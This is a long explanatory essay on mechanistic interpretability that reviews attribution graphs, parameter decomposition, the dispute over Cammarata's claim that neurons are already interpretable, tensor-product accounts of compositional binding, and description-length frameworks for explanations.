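3. With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. The researchers calculate each contribution with a version of the direct-effect formula.
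4. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features, errors, input words and possible outputs, and the edges are direct effects. They then remove nodes with little influence and group similar features by hand.

The corrected version gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. If a large share of the influence on an answer passes through error nodes, the graph reproduces the answer without explaining it.

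In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital, and both groups support the answer "Austin". The model thus seems to identify the state before the city. A weaker connection runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step procedure does not fully explain the answer. The researchers checked the graph by turning off the Texas features in the original model and turning on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers found the variable "state" by reading the graph.

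Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about 25 per cent of prompts, according to nanxingw, who publishes notes on interpretability papers. The published examples are therefore a selection, and the model may behave differently on the rest. Each graph also covers only one prompt, while a general algorithm has to hold across many.

Frozen attention leaves another gap. The graph can show that a head brought information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How much a head takes from a position depends on the product of a vector computed there and a vector computed at the position the head writes to. If both positions hold sums of features, this product is a sum over pairs of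 features, one from each position. The researchers can then identify the pairs responsible and add them to the graph.

### A comparison with a known circuit

A good way to test attribution graphs is to use them on a behaviour whose circuit researchers already understand. Michael Hanna and colleagues studied such a behaviour in the language model GPT-2 Small in 2023. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna's team found particular MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and boost years after it.

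In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. They drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, picked out its most influential features, and measured how each one affected the possible answers for every starting year.

Some features made sense, such as the one with the most influence on the answer "18", which activates on the larger years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. But when the researchers varied the starting year, this feature kept promoting years above 60 almost regardless of the change, so it would promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the reverse of what the task requires. A fourth promoted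 even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated on the "and" of "pros and cons".

Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant features without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed, but that the result is less clean than the neuron circuit. The narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table more than a comparison of numbers. Goodfire acknowledges that this may come partly from choosing features with a single prompt. Its method of measuring effects was also designed for neurons. Still, the finding shows a weakness in the argument that learned features are a network's own parts. Training rewards a transcoder for matching an MLP's outputs with few active features, and the transcoder could do this by splitting one general operation into many special cases. Dictionaries can also differ between training runs, which is awkward if each is supposed to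 list the network's actual parts.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids building an imitation by working on the weights themselves. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, but a single input should need only a little of it. If researchers could split the weights into pieces that the network uses on different occasions, each piece would be a candidate for one of its mechanisms. They look for a sum

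W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where W stands for all the weights and each P is a component of the same shape. Almost any network allows endless sums of this kind, so the method needs some way to choose between them.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, gives three criteria for a network's components, which Dan Braun and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. Faithfulness requires the components to add up to the original weights. Minimality requires the network to use as few of them as possible on any one input. Simplicity requires each component to span as few weight matrices and have as low a rank as possible. A component of rank 1, the lowest, computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and writes it out along a single direction.

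Braun's method estimates how much each component matters for an input, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It then adds up only the most important components, runs the network again with the sum as its weights, and trains the components to keep the output the same.

The equality network from earlier illustrates a good split. Before ReLU, its first layer computes a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c. Two of these numbers are the negatives of the other two, so the layer's weights split into two rank-1 components. P₁ computes a − b and writes it to h₁ and its negative to h₂. P₂ does the same with c − d for h₃ and h₄. Other pairs of components would also add up to the right weights, but with this pair the network can run without P₁ whenever a equals b and without P₂ whenever c equals d. Minimality therefore favours the two comparisons in the obvious algorithm, even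 though nobody has proposed an algorithm yet.

However, deciding which components an input needs is harder than it looks. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), where neither pair matches, removing components from the first layer has these effects:

| Components kept | First layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | True |
| P₁ only | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | False |
| P₂ only | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | False |
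| Neither | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | True |

The network gets the answer on this input by finding two mismatches. With both comparison components removed, it gives the same answer for a different reason. The smallest set of components that preserves the answer is therefore empty, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network needs neither comparison here.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) rules this out by requiring that every set of components that includes the important ones be enough to produce the output. It calls a decomposition that meets this requirement mechanistically faithful. If neither P₁ nor P₂ were important here, keeping P₁ alone would have to produce the output, and it does not. The decomposition meets the requirement only if both count as important.

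A large network has too many sets of components to try them all, so stochastic parameter decomposition samples them. It learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, and multiplies the component by g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance, which pushes g to be high only when the output depends on the component.

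Random sampling can miss the mistake in the equality network. If both components have an importance of zero, they usually both stay partly on, and the network still outputs True. It gives the wrong answer only when one component is more than 199 times as strong as the other, which happens in about one draw in 200. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls its method adversarial parameter decomposition. In machine learning, adversarial training usually means searching for the worst case, which here is keeping one component and removing the other.

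Another successor brings parameter decomposition closer to the work on features. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a weight matrix into components that each read a direction v and write a direction u. For an input x, the reconstructed output is

ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …,

where each g is the component's importance at that point in the text. This closely resembles a transcoder. The direction v determines what information a component takes in, g determines when it takes part, and u determines what it passes on. The main difference is that the components come from the network's own weights.

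The mathematics of parameter decomposition is attractive, but the evidence for the method is thin. Bushnaq and colleagues worked with toy models, where they could compare the components with mechanisms they believed they knew. Such beliefs can be wrong even for a toy model. One model used by Braun and colleagues appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which would be a striking case of a network packing computations together. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed that the model mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and argued that this probably explains its performance. A decomposition that found 100 neat mechanisms in this model might have confirmed what researchers expected.

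### The return to neurons

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had been wrong to look beyond neurons. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, mainly claims that a network's own mechanisms are already its readable parts, so researchers can study them directly instead of training a second model to untangle them. Cammarata had helped establish the view he was now disputing, first by co-writing early work on neurons in image models and then by leading a 2023 OpenAI project to explain neurons automatically.

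Cammarata's opening example is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron. He looked again at the images that activate it and concluded that it detects V-shapes, which appear in both the pointed faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If he is right, the network grouped these images by a property that people had not thought to look for.

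Cammarata calls the more general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one function and acquires related ones as the network trains. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think it arbitrary. Superposition also predicts neurons with several meanings, but it predicts that the meanings will be unrelated, because features that seldom occur together interfere least.

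The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers found the cat and car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, much of it should have remained, because neither the number of neurons nor the images changed. The comparison is good, but it depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

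For language models, the essay relies on what it calls preliminary audits. Neurons in the model it examines, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, can produce positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each side, or pole, separately. A neuron with a clear but different meaning on each side counts as two successes. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent.

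Press reports compared these figures with results from 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could then interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error should be only about 4 points in either direction, but the two percentages use different measures. The 2023 project scored an explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict a neuron's activations, which is a more demanding test than whether someone can find a main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves a different model.

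Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells tools for understanding and designing AI models. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the warmest public praise for the essay also came from OpenAI employees. None of this counts against the measurements, but it is a good reason for other groups to repeat them.

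### The dispute over "one meaning"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, his main objection is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together if the question is whether a network groups things for a reason, but they are two different things if the question is what an active neuron means on a particular input.

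With loose definitions, researchers also risk inventing the connection. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random, but Italy makes all of them. This fairly illustrates how a network might group things in ways that people overlook. It also shows how easily a clever person can find something in common among almost any five objects. Researchers can tell a discovery from an ingenious invention by testing whether the description predicts something new. For example, an "Italian products" neuron should respond to Italian coffee machines but not to German sports cars.

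Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take up this problem in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion paper, published on 10 November. They examine the small circuits around each neuron and sort its activity into modes, which separate its different jobs. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado and, in a rare mode, to tornadoes. AI agents write descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers test these in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activity from its description and producing new inputs for it. They also compare neurons with random directions in the same layer. If random directions were just as easy to describe, the quality of the descriptions would be due to the agents' skill rather than anything special about neurons. They conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The paper makes Cammarata's claim more precise, but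 it isn't an independent check because he co-wrote it.

Work from outside Goodfire followed two weeks later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, because the software is called John the Ripper. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would look clearly polysemantic.

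A neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers, scaled or reversed. If two unrelated concepts shared that pattern, the neuron would tend to add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers.

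These results support part of Cammarata's view, but they also explain why the argument over "one meaning" is hard to settle. The John neuron has one meaning if researchers count what it writes and at least two if they count what it reads. An algorithmic explanation needs both, since it has to cover when the neuron activates and what happens next. Measuring a neuron's effect directly is an improvement on listing the inputs that activate it, but the label "John" still omits what the neuron reads.

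Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Even perfect labels for every neuron would not reveal this, because the meaning would come from the combination.

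Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that such combinations are sometimes interpretable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Cammarata makes the bolder argument that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the part one cares about, because understanding each neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He hopes this might be most of what interpretability needs, but that is still highly speculative, as he acknowledges.

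### Computation without nameable parts

A more basic objection applies even if researchers label most neurons or features well. In 2024 Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind used the term "strong feature hypothesis" for the assumption that a network's computation consists entirely of features with meanings of their own, and argued that it could be wrong. A network might behave systematically without any part of it representing that behavior.

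The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about a chess program in the 1970s. The designer of a rival program criticised it for thinking it should get its queen out early. This was a true and useful description of how the program played, but nothing in the program represented "get the queen out early". The tendency came from many rules working together.

The equality network's mistakes on unequal pairs are a similar case. They begin when one difference is more than 199 times the other, but no neuron represents the number 199 or that rule. The rule follows from the weight of 0.99 in the final step. If the larger difference is p and the smaller is q, the network computes 0.01p − 1.99q, which is above zero only if p is more than 199 times q. A complete list of what the neurons mean would therefore leave out an important fact about how the network behaves.

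Neurons can also lack clear individual meanings for less radical reasons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three that do not involve superposition. Features may lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons, as in the rotated "p and q" network, and choosing better directions then solves the problem. A network may also store features in a non-linear form. Or it may build up a representation compositionally without using features at all, in which case there may be no list of features to find.

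Defenders of the parts-first approach can reply that not everything a network does needs a part of its own. Researchers don't have to find a neuron for "199" if they can derive the rule from neurons and weights they already understand. Parameter decomposition goes further. It defines a component only by what the network needs to produce its output, so a component could be a real mechanism without standing for anything a person could name. Cammarata similarly suggests thinking of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow", with each one letting some information through and blocking the rest. He writes that asking whether a neuron has a single meaning is then "almost the wrong question".

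The reply works in principle, but it gives up part of the approach's appeal. If some mechanisms have no nameable content, researchers can no longer read both the representations and the algorithm from the same list of parts. They would know the procedure, meaning which components act and when, but not what information it works on. Deriving a rule from the parts is easy with eight neurons, but with millions, researchers have to group the parts and describe each group in simpler terms, and that description is again a proposed algorithm that needs testing.

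## The case for compositional structure as the link

Explaining a whole requires an account of how its parts fit together. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a reader has to know which name goes where to understand either sentence. Some researchers think this compositional structure also connects representations to algorithms. If a network stores a sentence by assigning words to positions, its later steps need a way to look up the word in each position. A description of how the network stores the sentence would then also describe the operations that write and read it.

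Two proposals develop this idea. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose one mathematical form for activations that hold structured information, and derive several existing interpretability methods from it. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to explanations. They want an explanation to consist of parts that combine to match the network, and they prefer the shortest accurate explanation.

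### Why a sum of concepts loses word order

Much of the work on features relies on the linear representation hypothesis, often without stating it. Zhang and McCoy write it as a formal claim about a layer's activations, h:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Each c is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for one concept present in the input. Sparse autoencoders use the same sum but weight each vector by its concept's strength.

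Suppose the vector for John is (2, 1) and the vector for Mary is (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4) in either order, and "loves" adds the same vector to both sentences. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" therefore produce identical activations, and no later step could distinguish them.

A sentence can still be represented as a sum of concept vectors if the concepts are more specific, such as "John as the one who loves" and "Mary as the one who is loved". The sum then distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but the network needs a separate vector for every combination of word and position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this unlikely in a large language model because it would need so many vectors. The number alone may not rule it out, since superposition would let a large layer represent very many.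 A better objection is that nothing would connect the two vectors for John, so what the network learned about him in one position would not help in the other.

### Binding and unbinding

Zhang and McCoy use tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s. A structure consists of fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers written f ⊗ r. The whole structure is the sum of these grids:

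E = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the role of the lover be (1, 0) and the role of the loved be (1, 1). Binding John to the first gives a grid with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The two sentences now differ:

| Sentence | Lover's grid, by rows | Loved one's grid, by rows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 3) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (4, 1) |

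Unbinding recovers the filler in a given role, using a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other. For the lover, u is (1, −1). Taking the dot product of u with each row of the first sum gives (3 − 1, 4 − 3) = (2, 1), which is John. The same operation on the second sum gives (3 − 2, 4 − 1) = (1, 3), which is Mary. For the loved one, u is (0, 1), which selects the second column.

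Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, which for two roles means neither is a multiple of the other. Adding a third role, for the verb, would therefore require role vectors with at least three numbers. If both roles were (1, 0), both sentences would give the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which is just the plain sum. Adding concepts is therefore the special case in which every concept has the same role.

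Activations come as a list and not a grid, so Zhang and McCoy also allow a linear transformation:

h = W vec(E) + b,

where vec lays the grid out as a list, W is a matrix that stretches, rotates and resizes it, and b is a constant. Their hypothesis is that trained networks arrive at activations of this form even though nobody designed them to.

### Four methods from one equation

To test the hypothesis, Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder to imitate a network's activations. The encoder receives the fillers and roles in each input and learns their vectors along with W and b. They applied it to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences, and to six larger models processing sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Three of the larger models are language models, and the other three turn a whole sentence into one vector.

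With a fitted encoder, they could calculate the results of four existing methods without carrying them out in the usual way.

Additive analogies are the oldest of the four. Researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Under the tensor product hypothesis, changing the second number in a sequence from 1 to 5 always adds W vec((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), whatever the other numbers are. The vector for 2 1 7 minus the vector for 3 1 0 plus the vector for 3 5 0 should therefore give the vector for 2 5 7. In the small networks, the nearest match was the right sequence 99.2 per cent of the time.

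In this theory, a linear probe for the subject of a sentence can be calculated as an unbinding. It reverses W as far as possible, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with each known filler. In one kind of recurrent network trained to reverse sequences, an ordinary probe identified the last number every time but the first number only 59 per cent of the time. The calculated probe scored 100 and 57 per cent, so the theory reproduced both the ordinary probe's success on the last number and its failure on the first. The match was less close for the subject in one sentence model, where the ordinary probe scored 99 per cent and the calculated one 90.

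For sparse autoencoders, Zhang and McCoy constructed a dictionary with one feature for each combination of filler and role. On average, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in activations, slightly less than trained dictionaries did. An ordinary dictionary would list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as unrelated features, but in this one they share the filler "actor".

In a compositional account, activation patching amounts to replacing one filler. Zhang and McCoy calculated how changing the subject should change the activations, and used that difference instead of running the model a second time. The effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher across the layers and word positions of three language models.

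These results are impressive for a single equation, but they don't establish that the networks bind fillers to roles. All four derivations would also work if a network gave each combination its own unrelated vector and added those vectors up. The encoder is flexible enough to fit such a network too. In the sentence experiments, its 82 fillers had vectors of 128 or 256 numbers and its three roles had vectors of four, which is enough for W to map every combination to its own vector. To distinguish binding from a list of separate concepts, researchers have to test the encoder on combinations left out of its training.

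The encoder also fits language models less well than these comparisons suggest. It accounts for at least 90 per cent of the variation in the sentence models but only 64 to 74 per cent in the language models, even though just three words change from one sentence to the next.

### Do trained networks bind in this way?

A language model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to remember which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that every sufficiently large model from two families attaches a matching vector, which they call a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, identified directions that record the order in which entities and attributes appear, and showed that these affect which attribute the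 model recalls. Both studies show that models bind entities to attributes, but matching tags on separate words differ from several pairs packed into one vector.

McCoy and colleagues looked for tensor products directly by replacing a network's activations with a fitted tensor product and checking whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. The study is a companion to Zhang and McCoy's and shares an author with it, so it is not independent confirmation.

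They began with four kinds of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list, average accuracy after the replacement was at least 97 per cent in every case. When all letters had the same role, the replacement failed. But for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter, a single role worked well. This is a good control because it shows the method doesn't find positions in a network that doesn't need them.

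Roles that counted positions from the left also usually fitted the copying networks better, while roles that counted from the right usually fitted the reversing networks better. There were exceptions, but this is some evidence that a representation's form reflects the procedure that uses it.

The largest experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. The researchers replaced the activations for the variable part of each prompt at every layer. When they used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

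They then edited single bindings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model usually continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90 per cent of the time. Editing the activations at a word was mostly enough to change its identity, but changing its role also required edits at many other words, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure across the sentence.

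The test that distinguishes binding from a list of separate concepts uses combinations missing from training. McCoy and colleagues trained the tensor product without certain combinations, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If a network had no systematic way of binding, the best strategy for three unfamiliar combinations would be to assign the three leftover letters to the three empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six. The fitted tensor products did much better than this for almost every small network, for all seven language models tested on lists and sentences, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. On artificial networks with known structure, the test succeeded only when the network bound systematically.

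Zhang and McCoy's own version is weaker. Their recurrent networks still gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time on sequences with an unseen combination after their activations were replaced. But many of these sequences may contain only one unseen combination, and by McCoy and colleagues' standard, a single leftover item can be placed by elimination.

This is good evidence that the activations have systematic structure, at least for short inputs built from templates, but it is not evidence for the tensor product in particular. Several other schemes for binding vectors are special cases of the transformed tensor product, so the method would succeed with any of them, and McCoy and colleagues say they are not committed to one. They also had to supply the roles themselves. A 2020 method by Paul Soulos and colleagues can learn the roles, but the new experiments did not use it.

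McCoy and colleagues argue that networks approximate symbolic structure without implementing it exactly. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's activations at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences correctly from the real activations and 96 per cent from the fitted tensor products. They infer that the model holds a noisy version of a structure that the tensor product represents without noise. This is plausible, but the tensor product is built from the correct words and positions, so it has information that the model may have lost.

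In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on data where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This is puzzling if networks bind words to roles systematically, because they should then easily handle a familiar word in an unfamiliar position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes. If so, a network's representations could be compositional even though the network has no general procedure for composing them.

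This matters for unification because the experiments do not show how a network builds its bindings or what later layers do with them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate tensor products. The equation specifies an operation that would recover the subject, but researchers still have to find out whether the network performs it.

### Explanations that have to match in two ways

Gauderis and colleagues start from the whole computation instead of the activations at one point. Their framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. In it, a model has a syntax, a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and a semantics, the function each box computes. Davies and Khakzar used "semantic" differently, to refer to what a network represents.

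An explanation consists of two maps into human terms. The syntactic map, I_S, gives each part of the diagram an explanation. The semantic map, I_C, explains the function that a part computes. If ⟦f⟧ is the function computed by part f, then for every part

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

The maps commute when both routes lead to the same result. In the equality network, one box in the first layer takes a and b as inputs. Labelling it "compares the first pair" follows the syntactic route. Working out that it calculates the difference between a and b, and then describing that calculation, follows the semantic route. If the label were "compares the second pair", the routes would lead to different results and the explanation would fail.

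The condition rules out two common mistakes. One is to explain a model only by what it computes, which can give the same explanation for two models that work differently inside. The other is to rely only on the diagram, which can give parts names unrelated to what they compute.

This framework joins representational and algorithmic explanation by treating both features and mechanisms as parts of the diagram. They differ mainly in how far a researcher can break them down. This unity is broad because the definition doesn't require any particular form of representation, such as fillers and roles.

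### Accuracy and length in bits

Many explanations can meet the condition, including useless ones. "A mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. Gauderis and colleagues choose between explanations by description length, following a principle from statistics that the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest message. They split the message into two parts:

bits to describe the model's behaviour = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct it.

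The first part measures complexity, and the second measures unfaithfulness. Because researchers have access to the whole network, they can set a limit on error and look for the simplest explanation within that limit. The limit applies separately to each part of the network. Someone given only the explanation of a part must be able to reconstruct that part's function to within a chosen tolerance, so "a mathematical function" is too vague an explanation to pass.

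The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to measure, so the framework uses an upper bound:

L = L(D) + Σ L(⟦f⟧) + L_int.

L(D) is the length of the wiring's description, the sum is the total length of the descriptions of what each part computes, and L_int is how hard those parts are to interpret. The first two make up the representation complexity, which a computer can calculate, but L_int depends on the person interpreting the parts.

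Compressive refinement means redrawing the diagram so that the model behaves the same but has lower representation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a small classifier that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Version | Wiring | Parts | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
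| Animal and colour paths that share a stage | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Separating the paths gives the shortest description, and it also shows that the model recognises animals and colours independently.

Lower representation complexity doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because the new parts could be harder to interpret. The paper's parsimony criterion states that refinement reduces the total if and only if

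decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in L_int.

This follows directly from the definition of the total. It is also a result about the upper bound, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation.

### What the framework covers

Gauderis and colleagues arrange existing methods by how freely they redraw the network:

| What the method may redraw | Example | What it can miss |
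|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it explains only outputs | Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input | Differences between models that compute the same function |
| Nothing, because it uses the network's own divisions | Studies of attention heads | Units that cross those divisions or lie inside one |
| Each part separately | Transcoders | Patterns that span several parts |
| Everything, if the final output stays the same | Attribution graphs | Whether a new part corresponds to an original one |
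| Everything, because the researcher analyses a new model | Transformers trained with mostly zero weights | The original model |

The table shows a trade-off. A method with more freedom may find more natural parts, but those parts may have less to do with the original network.

The looser version of the definition requires a refinement to preserve only the final output, so it allows the equality network to be replaced with a diagram of an algorithm the network doesn't use. If the network's inputs are only 0 and 1, the answer is True exactly when the number of 1s is even. A diagram that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even therefore gives the right answer in all sixteen cases, and someone could explain each of its parts perfectly, even though nothing in the network counts 1s.

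Gauderis and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They suggest measuring error under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs, and they present their framework as a source of candidate algorithms to test with causal abstraction. Intervening to change the result of the first comparison would soon show that the counting diagram is wrong. But the evidence for the mechanism would then come from the intervention, and description length would only help researchers choose which algorithms to test.

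### Does the length depend on the language?

Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter and the chosen code. They call the code in their classifier example naive and say that the direction of the inequality matters more than the exact bit counts. That is right for the last two versions, since separating the paths reduces both the wiring and the number of weights, but not for the first. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single box, which explains the least, would have the shortest description, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the separate paths.

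By a standard theorem, switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest possible description by at most a fixed amount. This bound is useful for very long descriptions, but the fixed amount can easily exceed the difference in length between two explanations of a small model.

The same difficulty arises with tensor products. In Zhang and McCoy's sequence experiments, the networks' activations had 256 dimensions, and the filler and role vectors had 64 each. W alone therefore has 256 × 64 × 64 entries, or more than a million. A list with one activation vector for each of the 20 numbers in each of the six positions needs only about 31,000. By this count, the list of unrelated concepts is far shorter, even though the tests with missing combinations favour binding. The count is unfair to binding, because Zhang and McCoy did not try to make W small and found that much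 of it was redundant in a similar model. But a fairer count requires deciding which redundancies to remove, which is again a choice of code.

### Is a shorter explanation easier to understand?

Gauderis and colleagues say that a concise description is not necessarily easy for a person to interpret. For example, a refinement could shorten the description by replacing simple linear parts with fewer non-linear ones that nobody can understand.

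The paper's solution is to choose a code in which a model with a shorter description is always at least as easy for people to interpret. With such a code, which the paper calls comonotonic, any compressive refinement leaves the model no harder to interpret, so the parsimony criterion holds automatically. The result is valid, but it follows almost entirely from the assumption about the code. To construct the code, researchers would already need to know which models people find easier to interpret, which is what they hoped to learn from description length.

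In practice, they would have to guess. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models, because they think the regularities a successful model uses are often the ones people use too. They take this from a conjecture by Kola Ayonrinde, a co-author of the paper, and Louis Jaburi, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The formal results do not depend on the conjecture. If it is false for some model, Gauderis and colleagues expect the search for a shorter description to fail, which would at least be informative. But this holds only if the code tracks what people understand. If it doesn't, the search could succeed and produce a short description that people can't understand.

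The argument also requires the diagram to stay small. Its proponents cite a theorem about compositionally sparse functions, which can be split into a manageable number of steps that each depend on only a few variables. The theorem shows that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a sparse diagram, but not that a trained network uses that diagram or that anyone can find it. "Manageable" has a technical meaning here, so the diagram could still have far more steps than a person could read.

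The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no direct evidence that people understand shorter explanations better. Another reason for doubt, which Gauderis and colleagues point out, is that standard measures of description length assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader can easily unpack a short formula that takes a billion steps, but a person would much prefer a longer explanation that includes the intermediate steps. They mention epiplexity, a 2026 measure designed for readers with limited computing power, as a possible replacement.

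## The case for several frameworks at once

If the length of an explanation depends on who reads it, the best explanation may also depend on what the reader wants to do with it. Explanatory pluralists hold that understanding a complex system usually takes several models suited to different aims, and that these need not reduce to one. Biologists do not expect a single framework to cover both ecosystems and cells, and pluralists see no reason for interpretability researchers to expect one for neural networks.

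### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) start from how philosophers of science describe a mechanism, as a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. The firing of a brain cell can be a single step in one mechanism, and it can also be explained by a smaller mechanism, in which channels in the cell open and close. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the smaller mechanism is no more real than the larger one.

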